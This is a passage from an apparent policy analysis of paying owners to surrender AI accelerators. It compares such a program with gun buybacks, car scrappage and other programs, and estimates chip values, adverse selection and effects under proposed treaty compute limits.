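Ferrazares and colleagues offer adverse selection as one explanation for the lack of effect. They say it is perhaps to be expected when cities pay the same price for every gun, well below market value. But the small number of guns handed in may explain the result equally well. Charbonneau (2023) reviewed the research for RAND, a nonprofit research institute, in *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States*. She calls the evidence "limited and mixed at best" and adds that real effects could go undetected because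 people turn in only a tiny fraction of a community's guns.

The average buyback in the Ferrazares data collected 14 guns for every 10,000 people in the county. Americans own about 1.2 guns each, or 12,000 per 10,000 people, so the average buyback removes roughly 0.1% of the guns. If the surrendered guns were exactly as dangerous as the rest and crime fell in proportion, gun crime would fall by about 0.1%, a tenth of the smallest effect the study could rule out. Even if gun ownership in these cities were a quarter of the national rate, the expected fall would be only about 0.5%. The study is good evidence against large benefits, but it can't show whether buybacks collect the wrong guns or simply too few.

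Seattle's buyback had the same problem. Callahan and colleagues estimated that it took less than 1% of the handguns in the city's homes, but their telephone survey suggests a higher share. The survey found handguns in 14% of households, or about 33,000 homes, so the 1,700 handguns collected would be 5% of the total if each home had one, and half that if each had two. But Seattle had only about two gun homicides a month before the buyback and 3.5 a month in the six months after it, and nobody could have detected an improvement of a few percent amid swings that large.

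Wheeler (2022), in *Gun buy back programs probably don't work*, estimates that buybacks would need to be about 20 times larger before a reduction stood out from the normal variation in a city's crime. St. Louis came close to that size in 1991, when it collected 7,469 guns, almost 19 times the average, but a study that Ratcliffe and Huffer cite found no significant effect on violent crime there. Ratcliffe and Huffer tested 20 combinations of distance and time within 8,000 feet of Philadelphia's buyback sites and found no local effect in any of them. The events collected about 30 guns each, so any effect would have been small, and over short distances and periods the study could not reliably have detected even a 20% drop.

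### Where chips are like guns and where they differ

Boston's experience probably applies fairly well to chips. A program can change what people bring by setting conditions that officials can check, and an accelerator's model is at least as easy to check as a gun's type. Someone with smuggled H100s is also in much the same position as someone with an illegal pistol, and a promise of anonymity might not bring either of them in.

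Chip owners, however, are mostly companies, which will probably respond to prices more precisely than households do. Many gun owners were glad to get rid of a working gun and would have accepted very little for it. A cloud company knows what its chips are worth and won't hand over a working $15,000 chip for $6,000 just to get rid of it. A flat price could therefore produce stronger adverse selection among chips than the gun studies found.

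Corporate ownership also makes the authority's job easier. Five companies hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, so a government can negotiate with each of them over entire data centers instead of waiting to see who comes forward, as at a gun buyback. By contrast, between 350 and 465 million guns may be in circulation in the United States, according to The Trace, and nobody has a list of their owners.

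Chips also lose resale value faster than guns while remaining useful. A well-kept revolver from 1970 can still kill someone, and its price may have changed little in years. An accelerator's price can fall a long way in a few years while its speed stays the same. If an authority kept the same offer open for several years, owners would gradually find it worthwhile to surrender better chips. A city that offered $50 for a gun every year would have little reason to expect better guns over time.

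Guns and chips differ most in what a partial surrender achieves. One gun is enough for a shooting, so a person who gives up one of three guns is about as dangerous as before. More than half of buyback participants have another gun at home. Computing capacity adds up across chips, so an owner who gives up a third of it has a third less for training large models. An authority can measure that reduction directly, without relying on crime statistics as evaluations of gun buybacks do. A partial surrender does less to limit running a finished model, because an owner could give up most of a cluster and still have enough chips for that.

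Gun owners can also replace what they hand in. Manufacturers produced more than 16 million guns for the American market in 2020, and 3% of Seattle's respondents said they would put the money toward another gun or give it to the National Rifle Association. Charbonneau told The Trace that buybacks "don't change anything about anyone's ability to purchase a gun". Proposals to collect chips usually come with a halt to making new ones, so replacements could come only from the used market. Without a halt, a company could surrender its A100s and spend the payment on newer accelerators.

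## Which accelerators owners would give up first

The argument's third premise is that the chips a program most needs to collect are the ones owners value most. Hourly rental rates and resale prices give a rough idea of what each generation of accelerators is worth to its owners. In 2026 those prices have supported the premise only in part. Newer chips still cost more, but old ones have kept much more of their value than most observers expected.

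### How an owner values a chip

An owner's reservation value for a chip is its resale price or its value in use, whichever is higher. This formula gives the value in use:

value in use = the sum, over each remaining year, of (hours rented × hourly rent − power − space − upkeep) ÷ (1 + discount rate)^(years from now)

The discount rate reflects that income next year is worth less than income today and is less certain. The chip's remaining life ends when it breaks down or when its yearly income no longer covers its running costs. A company that uses its own chips, as Google does, can replace the rent in the formula with what it would pay to rent the same capacity elsewhere.

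The rents in the calculation below come from two sources. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), actual deals at specialist AI cloud companies averaged $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists advertised prices for November of $1.94 for an A100 and $3.92 for an H100. The A100's advertised price is about half the H100's, so it would rent for about $1.37 an hour if the same ratio holds for actual deals.

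Rents will change over a chip's life. Ornn, which runs a trading platform for computing capacity, estimates in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that the hourly price of a three-year rental contract should be 84% of the one-month price for an A100 and 68% for an H100. The calculation uses these percentages to forecast average rent, although they are analysts' estimates and nobody has to trade at the estimated prices.

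The other inputs are rough assumptions. Each chip has three years left and is rented out 80% of the time, which was the average occupancy of the A100s that Ornn tracked between March and September. Including its share of the server's power, an A100 draws 0.8 kilowatts and an H100 draws 1.3. Electricity, cooling and space together cost 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, upkeep costs $2,000 a year, and the discount rate is 15%.

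| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rent per hour over three years | $1.15 | $1.87 |
| Rental income per year | $8,050 | $13,100 |
| Power, cooling and space per year | $1,750 | $2,850 |
| Upkeep per year | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Net income per year | $4,300 | $8,250 |
| Value in use | about $9,800 | about $18,800 |

In August 2026, Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of a hardware marketplace, listed an A100 at $9,490 and an H100 at $25,860. On these figures, the A100's owner would do slightly better to keep it and would want about $9,800 to give it up. The H100's owner would do better to sell and would want about $25,900, less the cost of finding a buyer. The H100's resale price is plausible, since two more years of the same income would raise its value in use to about $27,700.

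The A100 and H100 are both well above the point at which Princeton CITP expects an old chip to lose its value. At these costs, an A100 would be worth running at any rent above about 54 cents an hour, and an H100 at any rent above about 69 cents. Average rents would have to be less than half the forecast before owners wanted to switch either chip off.

### Prices by generation in 2026

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing capacity, found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 (*The Great GPU Shortage*, 2026). According to SemiAnalysis, most people in the industry had expected a year earlier that H100 rents would fall as Blackwell chips arrived. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years before.

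By April 2026, H100 rents had not fully returned to their early peak. One-year contracts were $2.10 to $2.70, compared with $2.65 to $3.30 in the second half of 2023, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Short-term rents kept climbing after that. In early September, Ornn's index stood at $3.28 an hour for an H100, up 22% in a month, $4.56 for an H200 and $6.75 for a B200, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

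Older A100s are still in demand too. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in renting AI chips, has signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports this from the company's August earnings call, where its chief executive also said that prices for earlier generations were at or above where they were years ago. CoreWeave has an interest in saying so, because investors worry that its chips will lose value quickly. The contract is better evidence than the chief executive's statement, since a customer has agreed to pay for those chips for three more years.

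One reason for the high rents is a shortage of new chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that chip production has replaced electricity as the main limit on new computing capacity. Meta has extended the planned life of some older data centers because it can't get new servers fast enough.

The A100 is also still cost-competitive for some kinds of work. Ornn estimated the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each word it produces. At full use, a million output tokens (word fragments) cost $0.12 on rented A100s and $0.27 on H100s. On an older model that uses all its parameters every time, the A100 was slightly more expensive, at $0.28 against $0.26. The comparison is rough, because the gpt-oss results come from different test setups and Ornn had to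 estimate the A100's result on the older model. Still, it suggests that low-priced work that can wait for results could keep A100s in use for years. Between March and September, the share of listed A100s that were rented rose from 74% to 90%, even as the number on offer grew.

The table below combines Sarı's advertised rents for November with Stoa's resale prices from August. The last column divides the resale price by the chip's capacity in H100-equivalents, taken as 0.3 for an A100, 1 for an H100 or H200, and 2.3 for a B200.

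| Chip | Rent per hour | Resale price | Resale price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.94 | $9,490 | about $31,600 |
| H100 | $3.92 | $25,860 | $25,860 |
| H200 | $4.61 | $33,850 | $33,850 |
| B200 | $7.99 | $43,860 | about $19,100 |

A program that paid the same price for every chip would get A100s first, consistent with the third premise. Per unit of capacity, however, the B200 is the cheapest of the four. A program that paid $20,000 per H100-equivalent would collect B200s at $46,000 each. It would not get A100s, because it would offer $6,000 for each, less than their owners could get elsewhere. Whether owners give up their old chips first therefore depends on whether the program pays per chip or per unit of capacity.

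The resale prices are much less certain than the rents. Stoa does not give the condition of the chips behind its prices and labels some of its quotes as illustrative. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (April 2026) put used A100s much lower, at $2,800 to $4,500. A100s come with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, and rents rose between April and August, but neither seems enough to explain the gap between the two sources. A flat offer of $6,000 brings in every A100 in the example fleet at Standard Mobile Company's prices, but only the dead chips at Stoa's.

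Data from Silicon Data, a firm that tracks chip prices, point toward the higher figure. 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026) reports that the firm found used B200s selling for 158% of their launch price in September, and A100s and H100s worth far more than standard accounting would imply. The article deserves some caution because an AI system wrote it and it describes a rise in B200 rents from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80 as an increase of 50% to 80%. Silicon Data's founder also runs Compute Exchange, the marketplace for used chips that SiliconANGLE described.

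Chips are even scarcer in China, where US export controls keep out most of Nvidia's best products. After a smuggling crackdown this year, the black-market price of A100 servers there tripled to as much as $82,000, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). If those servers hold eight chips each, as is common, that is about $10,000 per chip, close to Stoa's price.

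### The fall in rents since November

The market for Nvidia chips has weakened in the past few weeks. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus in late November. According to a summary of that report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips dropped by 30% to 40% within weeks. New US export controls left more chips on the American market, while higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers reduced demand.

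Other prices reported in the same weeks fell less. SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, though Elon Musk said prices for large training clusters were still rising. The head of Featherless AI, a company that rents chips, said it had signed contracts of three to five years for B200s and B300s at 20% below October's average. Ornn's hourly price for B200s fell only 8.8% between November 8 and 24.

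More capacity may reach the market soon. Anthropic has returned some of the chips it was renting, according to a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Brokers told The Information that some startups were quietly trying to pass rented servers on to others (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, December 3). Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents rose during 2026 while the prices customers pay for AI output fell sharply and companies slowed their spending on AI. AI companies may not be able to keep paying high rents if their own prices keep falling.

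These reports are almost entirely about Blackwell chips, the newest that are widely available. They contain no comparable figures for A100s or H100s, and cheaper Blackwells will probably lower rents for older chips too. But if the newest chips fall furthest in price, the gap between generations will narrow. A B200 that lost 35% of its August resale price would sell for about $28,500, only about 10% more than an H100 sold for in August.

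Older chips are cheaper than newer ones, but for now they are still valuable. The A100, a six-year-old design, rents for half as much as an H100 and probably sells for between $3,000 and $10,000. A program that offered a few thousand dollars per chip, assuming owners were eager to get rid of their old ones, might attract very few working chips of any generation. That could change quickly if the surplus lasts.

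### Faulty chips

Chips that no longer work are the easiest to part with. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, puts the failure rate of data-center GPUs at about 9% a year, a figure from Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model. If 9% of an owner's chips failed permanently each year and the owner replaced none of them, about a quarter would be dead after three years. The real share is almost certainly lower, because Meta counted faults that interrupted training, and engineers can fix some of those by restarting a machine or swapping a part.

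Many damaged chips would also stay out of a surrender program because they can be repaired. The Chinese repair firm in the BNN Bloomberg article charged up to $2,800 per GPU. At Stoa's prices, a repairer certain of success could pay nearly $6,700 for a broken A100 and about $23,000 for a broken H100 and still break even. A broken H100 may therefore be worth more than a working A100, so an owner might surrender the working A100 first. In practice, repairers would pay less because some repairs fail and they need a profit.

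It is hard to say what a dead chip sells for, because dealers rarely publish those prices. A chip beyond repair is worth only its parts and materials, and its owner may even have to pay someone to take it away. But interest in recovering value from retired hardware is growing. In *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Vincent (2026) reports that Linda Li of the recycling company Re-Teck argues operators should plan the next use of AI hardware before they install it.

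Owners would first surrender chips that are beyond repair under almost any flat price. They would then surrender chips with intermittent faults, like the ones Delta's engineers removed, because they know about the fault and a used-chip buyer might discover it. Chips under warranty are an exception, since an owner has no reason to give the government a faulty B200 that the manufacturer will replace for free.

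### Which chips different owners would hand in first

No program has tested how any of the owners below would behave, so the comparison rests on their incentives.

A large cloud company that is short of electricity comes closest to the third premise. At November's advertised rents, an A100 brings in about $2.40 an hour per kilowatt, an H100 about $3.00 and a B200 about $4.40, assuming a B200's share of its server's power is 1.8 kilowatts. If the company has B200s waiting for power, each A100 it switches off frees power for chips that bring in more per kilowatt, so it would give up its A100s first and then its H100s. It would still want at least their resale price, but trying to sell 100,000 A100s at once would push that price down, which might make a government's offer attractive.

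Limited power can also help keep old chips profitable, Tom's Hardware notes, because many older data centers can't supply or cool a rack of the newest servers. Their owners can't simply swap A100s for B200s. According to CNAS, the typical problem in 2026 has been too few chips, so companies short of power are probably less common than they were a year or two ago.

An insolvent cloud company might do the reverse and hand in its newest chips first. It probably bought them recently with borrowed money, and lenders want cash before prices fall further. Its A100s may be earning steady rent under long contracts, which makes them easier to keep or to sell as a going business. If B200s are standing idle, as the reports from November suggest some are, the company would welcome a government that could pay quickly for thousands of them.

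The company may not be free to choose, however. McNulty describes a $5 billion loan to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that lets the lenders take over its 200,000-GPU cluster near Memphis if it defaults and rent it out until they are repaid. After a default, a program would have to make its offer to the lenders. They might accept less than the chips are worth to a cloud company, because they have no data-center engineers of their own and, as McNulty points out, a cluster can lose value if the staff who know how to run it leave.

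A university rarely rents out its chips, so it would value them by what they would cost to replace. A laboratory that uses an A100 half the time would pay about $8,500 a year to rent one at November's advertised rate, and CNAS warns that rising prices could shut academic researchers out. Such a laboratory would keep even quite old chips. It would first give up those it lacked the staff or money to run, which could include good H100s after a grant ended. Buying from universities would also remove computing capacity from the owners least able to replace it.

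Holders of smuggled chips might give up their best ones first, because the risk of getting caught lowers the value of keeping a chip, and that risk may be greatest for the best chips. If a B200 would sell for $50,000 on the black market, but its holder thinks there is a 50% chance that the authorities will seize it first, it is worth $25,000 to that holder. An A100 that would sell for $10,000, with a 10% chance of seizure, is worth $9,000. If a surrender program offered 60% of the black-market price and a promise not to prosecute, the holder would gain by surrendering the B200 for $30,000 but would keep the A100 rather than accept $6,000.

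An amnesty only encourages holders to surrender chips if they fear prosecution. A Chinese company that bought smuggled H100s may have broken American law but not Chinese law, so a promise from Washington not to prosecute would mean little to it. Enforcement can also make a buyback more expensive. The crackdown in China tripled the price of A100 servers there, so an authority trying to buy them would have to pay far more than it would have a few months earlier.

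A military is the owner least likely to take part. It doesn't earn rent from its chips and may value computing capacity far above the market price, so no ordinary payment would persuade it. Surrendering chips would also reveal something about what it has. If it surrendered any, it would probably start with surplus hardware from offices and unclassified research, whatever the generation. An old chip built into a weapon or a secure system could be among the last it gave up, because replacing the chip might mean testing and approving the whole system again.

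## Whether handing in the weakest chips does any good

The fourth premise of the argument is that a surrender program does little good if owners hand in mostly old and broken chips, because the chips that matter are the ones they keep. That depends on what would otherwise have happened to the surrendered chips and on which of the three aims the program has. For one of those aims, old chips matter much more than their speed suggests.

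### How a surrender can achieve nothing

Additionality is the part of a program's result that would not have happened without the program. Paying an owner to surrender a chip may add nothing, either because the owner was about to retire it anyway or because they spend the money on a better chip.

Counting capacity over time captures both effects. A chip as fast as one H100 that would have run for another three years provides three H100-equivalent-years, so:

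net capacity removed = (capacity surrendered × years it would otherwise have run) − (capacity bought with the payment × years it will run)

At a flat price of $6,000 per chip, the owner of the example fleet hands in 100 dead chips and 300 A100s and receives $2.4 million. Handing in the dead chips does no good. The benefit of handing in the A100s, which together have a capacity of 90 H100-equivalents, depends on what the owner would otherwise have done with them and what the owner does next. In the last row, the owner spends the payment on 68 B200s at $35,000 each.

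| What the owner does | Removed (H100-equivalent-years) | Added | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have run the A100s for three more years, and buys nothing | 270 | 0 | 270 |
| Would have retired the A100s in six months, and buys nothing | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Would have run the A100s for three more years, and buys B200s that run for three years | 270 | 469 | −199 |

The authority pays about $8,900 per H100-equivalent-year in the first case and about $53,000 in the second. In the third case, it pays the owner to expand.

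The third case is probably too pessimistic. A company that can make money from B200s would usually borrow to buy them, whether or not a government had just paid it $2.4 million. The electricity freed by handing in the old chips may matter more than the cash. On the power figures used earlier, 300 A100s draw about 240 kilowatts, which is enough to run 133 B200s with a total capacity of about 306 H100-equivalents.

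Replacement is also a bigger problem for a program meant to limit a particular company or country than for one meant to limit the world's capacity. If factories sell every accelerator they can make, an extra B200 bought by one company is unavailable to others, and the world's capacity still falls by the 90 H100-equivalents surrendered. The same is true after a halt to manufacturing, when replacements have to come from other owners. World capacity recovers only if the payments lead manufacturers to make more chips or sell ones that would otherwise sit unused.

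A100s still rent for more than twice what they cost to run, so most working ones surrendered this year would otherwise have stayed in use. But an owner who expects three more years of income wants a higher payment, so the chips an authority can buy cheaply are generally those with the least useful life left.

### What car scrappage programs achieved

Programs that pay people to scrap old cars have faced the problem of additionality since 1990, when the oil company Unocal offered $700 each for pre-1971 cars in the Los Angeles area. Scrapping a car prevents only the pollution it would still have caused. That amount is its emissions per mile multiplied by the miles it had left, which nobody can observe once the car is gone.

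Sandler (2012), in *Clunkers or Junkers*, estimated how much pollution a long-running local program in California prevented by retiring cars. He used the state's emissions inspection records to build a history of how much owners had used each car. He then compared the retired cars with similar ones that were not retired early, and used what happened to the second group to estimate how much the retired cars would have polluted. If an owner hands in a car knowing that its transmission is failing, the car has less life left than others that look the same in the records, and the estimate overstates the program's benefit.

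Even so, Sandler found adverse selection throughout the period his inspection data cover, 1998 to 2010. *Money for nothing* (Vrijburg and Dimitropoulos, 2025) summarizes his results. The retired cars had relatively few miles left, and the program prevented much less pollution than expected. It also became steadily less cost-effective as the vehicle fleet depreciated. A chip program that stayed open for years could lose cost-effectiveness in the same way. Falling resale prices would bring in better models, but each chip would arrive with less of its working life left.

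A survey of people who sold cars to the San Francisco Bay Area's buyback, probably the program Sandler studied, gives a more favorable picture. The regional air quality agency that runs the program reports retiring more than 90,000 vehicles since 1996 (BAAQMD 2021). According to Access Magazine's *Scrapping Old Cars*, the survey reached over 1,200 sellers, each paid $500. They thought their cars would have lasted about three more years, which is what the state's rules assume. A quarter said that without the program they would have junked or donated the car, a little over a quarter would have kept it, and about 40% would have tried to sell it.

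If three-quarters of the cars would have stayed on the road for three years, the program removed an average of 2.25 years of driving per car, only 25% less than the official assumption. But the sellers were guessing how long their cars would have lasted, while Sandler looked at what happened to similar cars. A car can also last three years without being driven much, and the survey found that participants drove less than the average Californian. The people who relied most on old cars kept them, probably because $500 would not buy another reliable one.

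#### Cash for Clunkers

The largest American scrappage program, "Cash for Clunkers", ran for a few weeks in the summer of 2009. The federal government paid $3,500 or $4,500 to people who traded in an old vehicle for a new one that used less fuel. It issued more than 677,000 rebates from a budget of $3 billion, according to *Subsidizing Replacement of Motor Vehicles* (Canis 2020), a report for Congress. The vehicles traded in averaged 15.8 miles per gallon and the new ones 24.9.

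Hoekstra, Puller and West (2017) found in *Cash for Corollas* that more than half of the subsidies went to households that would have bought a car during the same two months anyway. The rest bought at most eight months earlier than they otherwise would have. The studies that Canis reviews estimate between 125,000 and 542,000 extra sales, a wide range largely because their estimates of how many sales the program only brought forward differ.

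These figures measure extra purchases, but the goal of a chip program is extra destruction. Cash for Clunkers could take a working car off the road even when the rebate didn't increase sales. Someone who would have bought a new car anyway would often have traded in the old one, and the dealer might have resold it to a driver who kept it going for years. The program made dealers disable the engine instead. But the trade-ins were 16 years old on average, and Linn (2020), in the Resources for the Future paper *How Targeted Vehicle Scrappage Subsidies Can Reduce Pollution Effectively*, argues that owners would probably have scrapped many of them within a few years. He puts the cost at about $300 per metric ton of carbon dioxide avoided, well above that of other programs at the time.

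#### Paying for what a car has left

Linn also simulated better-targeted payments. His model follows American household vehicles from 2017 to 2050 and predicts how many more owners would scrap a car for a given payment, based on how scrappage has responded to used-car values. A flat $500 for any vehicle more than ten years old costs the government $610 per ton of carbon dioxide. Spending the same total but setting each payment in proportion to the vehicle's expected future emissions, estimated from its age and whether it is a car or a light truck, cuts that cost by about 25%. In a second version of the model, adding each car's odometer reading improves cost-effectiveness by a further 32%. Linn concludes that targeting could cut the cost by about half, though he describes his numbers as rough. He assumes, for example, that two cars of the same model and year will cover the same distance over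 their lives.

The better offers in this simulation pay more for younger cars. Old cars pollute more per mile, but their remaining miles fall even faster with age, so a middle-aged car will usually emit more over the rest of its life than an old one. A new accelerator is faster than an old one and will also run for longer. If an A100 has three years left, an H100 five and a B200 six, they would provide about 0.9, 5 and 14 H100-equivalent-years of computing. A program that attracts mostly old chips therefore does even worse at cutting computing capacity than one that attracts mostly old cars does at cutting pollution.

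#### Rules that helped

A Dutch government car scrappage program did better by restricting who could take part. It ran in 2009 and 2010 and paid €750 to €1,750 per vehicle. Owners had to have held the car since before March 2008, more than a year before the program began, and the car needed a roadworthiness approval with at least three months left. These rules kept out wrecks and cars that dealers had in stock. Vrijburg and Dimitropoulos estimate that the program roughly doubled the rate at which owners scrapped eligible gasoline cars, so about half the scrappage would not have happened then without it. About 40% of the extra scrappage came from people who sold their old car sooner than they had planned.

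Even this program was expensive for what it achieved. Vrijburg and Dimitropoulos put the value of the cleaner air and lower carbon emissions at about 30% of the average subsidy for a gasoline car and 48% for a diesel, though they warn that the figures depend heavily on their assumptions. The figures exclude the benefits of safer cars and of giving money to poorer households.

The other program, California's Replace Your Ride, paid only low- and middle-income households in areas with bad air, and paid more if they bought a cleaner replacement. Sheldon and Dua (2018), in *Vehicle Retirement and Replacement Policy*, estimate that at least 54% of battery-electric, 44% of plug-in hybrid and 78% of ordinary hybrid purchases by eligible buyers would not have happened without the program. They cite shares of 17% for the federal plug-in subsidy and 7% for a California rebate open to every buyer. Replace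 Your Ride had replaced only 580 vehicles by January 2016, and more people wanted to join than the budget allowed, so the study can't show how many extra old cars it retired.

Car scrappage programs are meant to get owners to buy a replacement, because a newer car is cleaner. A chip program has the opposite aim, so it could pay only owners who agree not to buy new accelerators for several years. That condition would be easier to enforce against Microsoft than against a small company, which could rent chips or buy them through an affiliate.

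### Idle fields and idle boats

Farm policy has the same difficulty. Governments trying to reduce a crop surplus have paid farmers to leave some of their land unplanted, and farmers choose their worst fields. Agricultural economists call the resulting shortfall slippage. Suppose a farm has 80 acres that yield 150 bushels each and 20 acres that yield 75. If the farmer idles the 20 poor acres, the planted area falls by 20% but the harvest falls by only 11%, and by less still if the farmer puts more fertilizer on the rest.

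Chip owners could do something similar by working their remaining chips harder. Suppose every working chip in the example fleet is busy 80% of the time. The 300 A100s then do the work of 72 H100s running nonstop. The 400 H100s have spare capacity equal to 80 H100s, so they could take over all of that work. The owner would have less capacity for a single large training run but would serve as many customers as before.

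When governments buy fishing boats to reduce overfishing, the owners keenest to sell are often those who catch little or have stopped fishing. In a fleet of 100 licensed boats, 20 might never leave port, 30 might catch a tenth of the fish and 50 might catch the rest. A program that buys the 20 idle boats and the 20 active boats that catch the least removes 40% of the fleet but at most 7% of the catch. Buying an idle boat still has some value as a precaution, because a licensed boat can go back to sea when fish prices rise. The same is true of buying an A100 that sits switched off in a storeroom.

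### What a small cluster of old chips can do

How much of a precaution it is to hand in a few old chips depends on what they could be used for. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, above which a cluster would have to go into a monitored facility. A group of chips is over the limit if it has more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which would cost roughly $400,000 at August's resale prices.

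The limit makes more sense alongside the treaty's limits on training, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The treaty would require monitoring of any run above 10²² operations, and would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ and further training of an existing model beyond 10²³. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ threshold for new models.

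The example fleet's 300 A100s amount to 90 H100-equivalents, more than five times the limit. Unlike the H100, the A100 doesn't support 8-bit training, so its figure in the table is based on 16-bit training, again at an assumed half of peak speed.

| Time to reach | 16 H100s | 300 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations (monitoring begins) | 7 days | 2.6 days |
| 10²³ operations (limit on further training of an existing model) | 73 days | 26 days |
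| 10²⁴ operations (limit on new models) | 2 years | 8.5 months |

These times are underestimates, because they ignore breakdowns and the slower links between older chips. Still, an owner who hid 300 A100s could use them to break the treaty's main limit within a year, even though the people running a flat-price program would consider those chips the least valuable they collect.

The treaty's 1,280-gigabyte memory limit is even tighter for old chips. Seventeen 80-gigabyte A100s exceed it, although together they have only about five H100-equivalents of computing capacity. To run a finished model, chips need enough memory to hold it. According to Barnett, the leading openly available models take up around 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen of those A100s could just hold one, so the 300 in the example fleet could run about 18 copies. At $6,000 each, 17 A100s cost $102,000, while 17 H100s with the same total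 memory would cost $255,000 at the example's reservation value of $15,000 each. An authority worried about people running a dangerous model would get more memory for its money from old chips.

Other proposals set their limits much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list two that start regulating at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s at 16 bits, and ban training only above 10²⁷ operations. The 300 A100s would fall just below the lower threshold and would take about 700 years to reach 10²⁷ operations. Under rules like these, surrendering them would do almost nothing.

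The right limit will probably fall over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that 300 A100s could train in eight and a half months today would take them less than three months a year from now. A treaty could restrict research to slow this down, as Barnett proposes, but no one knows how well that would work.

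### Judging old chips against each aim

Surrendering old chips does almost nothing to reduce the world's total computing capacity. Buying 100,000 working A100s at August's resale price would cost nearly $950 million and remove 30,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.15% of the stock at the end of 2025. At the rate Broadcom shipped Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, TPUs alone would replace that capacity in about a day and a half. The fourth premise is therefore right about programs that aim to cut total capacity.

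The objection that handing in the weakest chips does little good applies much less to programs that aim to remove unmonitored chips. An A100 in a hyperscaler's data center is of little concern while it stays there, so surrendering it has little immediate effect. But large companies have less use for old chips as they install new ones, and a chip that enters the used market may pass through several owners until the authority loses track of it. Similarly, the Bay Area survey found that about 40% of sellers would otherwise have tried to sell their car to someone else, who might have driven it more.

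Additionality depends on who would have received the chips next, as well as on what the owner gives up. A company that was about to sell its A100s loses little capacity by surrendering them, so the surrender seems to achieve almost nothing if only that owner is counted. But if the buyer would have been outside the monitoring system, the surrender prevents the kind of transfer the authority was worried about. In the fleet example, a surrender six months before retirement removes only 45 H100-equivalent-years from the owner, but it could also stop five unmonitored clusters from forming. How often that would happen is unknown, because nobody publishes where retired accelerators end up.

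Collecting old chips also helps inspectors work out how many remain, though less than the number collected suggests. Dead chips are nearly as useful for this as working ones. If a manufacturer's records show that it sold an owner 1,000 chips and the owner surrenders 400, inspectors have 600 left to find. Without such records, they can't tell from the 400 surrendered chips how many remain.

### The case for taking what owners offer

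Voluntary surrender of the weakest chips helps mainly by keeping them from other people, because the owners who volunteer are mostly not the ones to worry about. A university that gives up 20 old A100s was probably never going to train a prohibited model, but someone who stole them or bought them cheaply might. Every chip destroyed is one fewer that could end up in the wrong hands, and fears about small clusters give this argument some force. But the program would have to collect a large share of the old chips on the market to make them hard to get.

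Defenders can also point out that inspectors would have less to look for, but the benefit depends on which chips are handed in. An inspector has to visit a warehouse whether it holds 1,000 chips or 600, so a partial surrender from every site saves hardly any visits. By contrast, a small company that hands in its only 30 A100s saves the inspectors a trip. A program designed to help inspectors would therefore pay extra for emptying a site or getting a cluster below the treaty's limit, even if the chips were weak.

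### The case against

The critics' simplest complaint is that the flat offer overpays. The example fleet's owner gets twice what the chips are worth to it. That money could instead pay for inspectors or better chips, although the sums are small next to what companies spend on AI, and a government that feared a catastrophe might not mind overpaying. Buying only the fleet's H100s would remove capacity for $15,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $26,700 under the flat offer, which also pays for the dead chips.

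False reassurance is a more serious risk. An authority will sound more successful if it announces that it has collected 40% of a fleet's chips than if it announces that it has collected 9.5% of the fleet's capacity. Cash for Clunkers shows how easily a program's results can be overstated. Congress gave the agency in charge 60 days to report its results, and the agency announced that the program had created or saved 60,000 jobs. Later studies that Canis reviews put the figure between about 3,600 and just over 40,000. The government's auditors also found that some disposal facilities had not followed the rules, so the agency could not always confirm that the old cars had been crushed. Surrendered chips would be smaller and more valuable than scrapped cars, and easier to slip back onto the market.

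An authority can avoid a misleading headline by reporting the total computing capacity surrendered instead of the number of chips, and by destroying the chips in front of outside observers. It may not want to, since a government that has just spent a lot of money has an incentive to publish the more flattering number.

The critics' last objection is that the owner keeps its best chips. This may do little harm if, as suggested earlier, inspectors are watching the remaining 860 H100-equivalents, and defenders can add that nobody expected a buyback to deal with those. Without inspections, more than 90% of the owner's capacity goes unwatched. An authority that could afford only one of the two measures would probably do better to inspect the remaining 860 H100-equivalents than to buy 90 H100-equivalents of A100s, unless the owner was about to sell the A100s to someone the authority couldn't trace.

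## Paying by performance and condition

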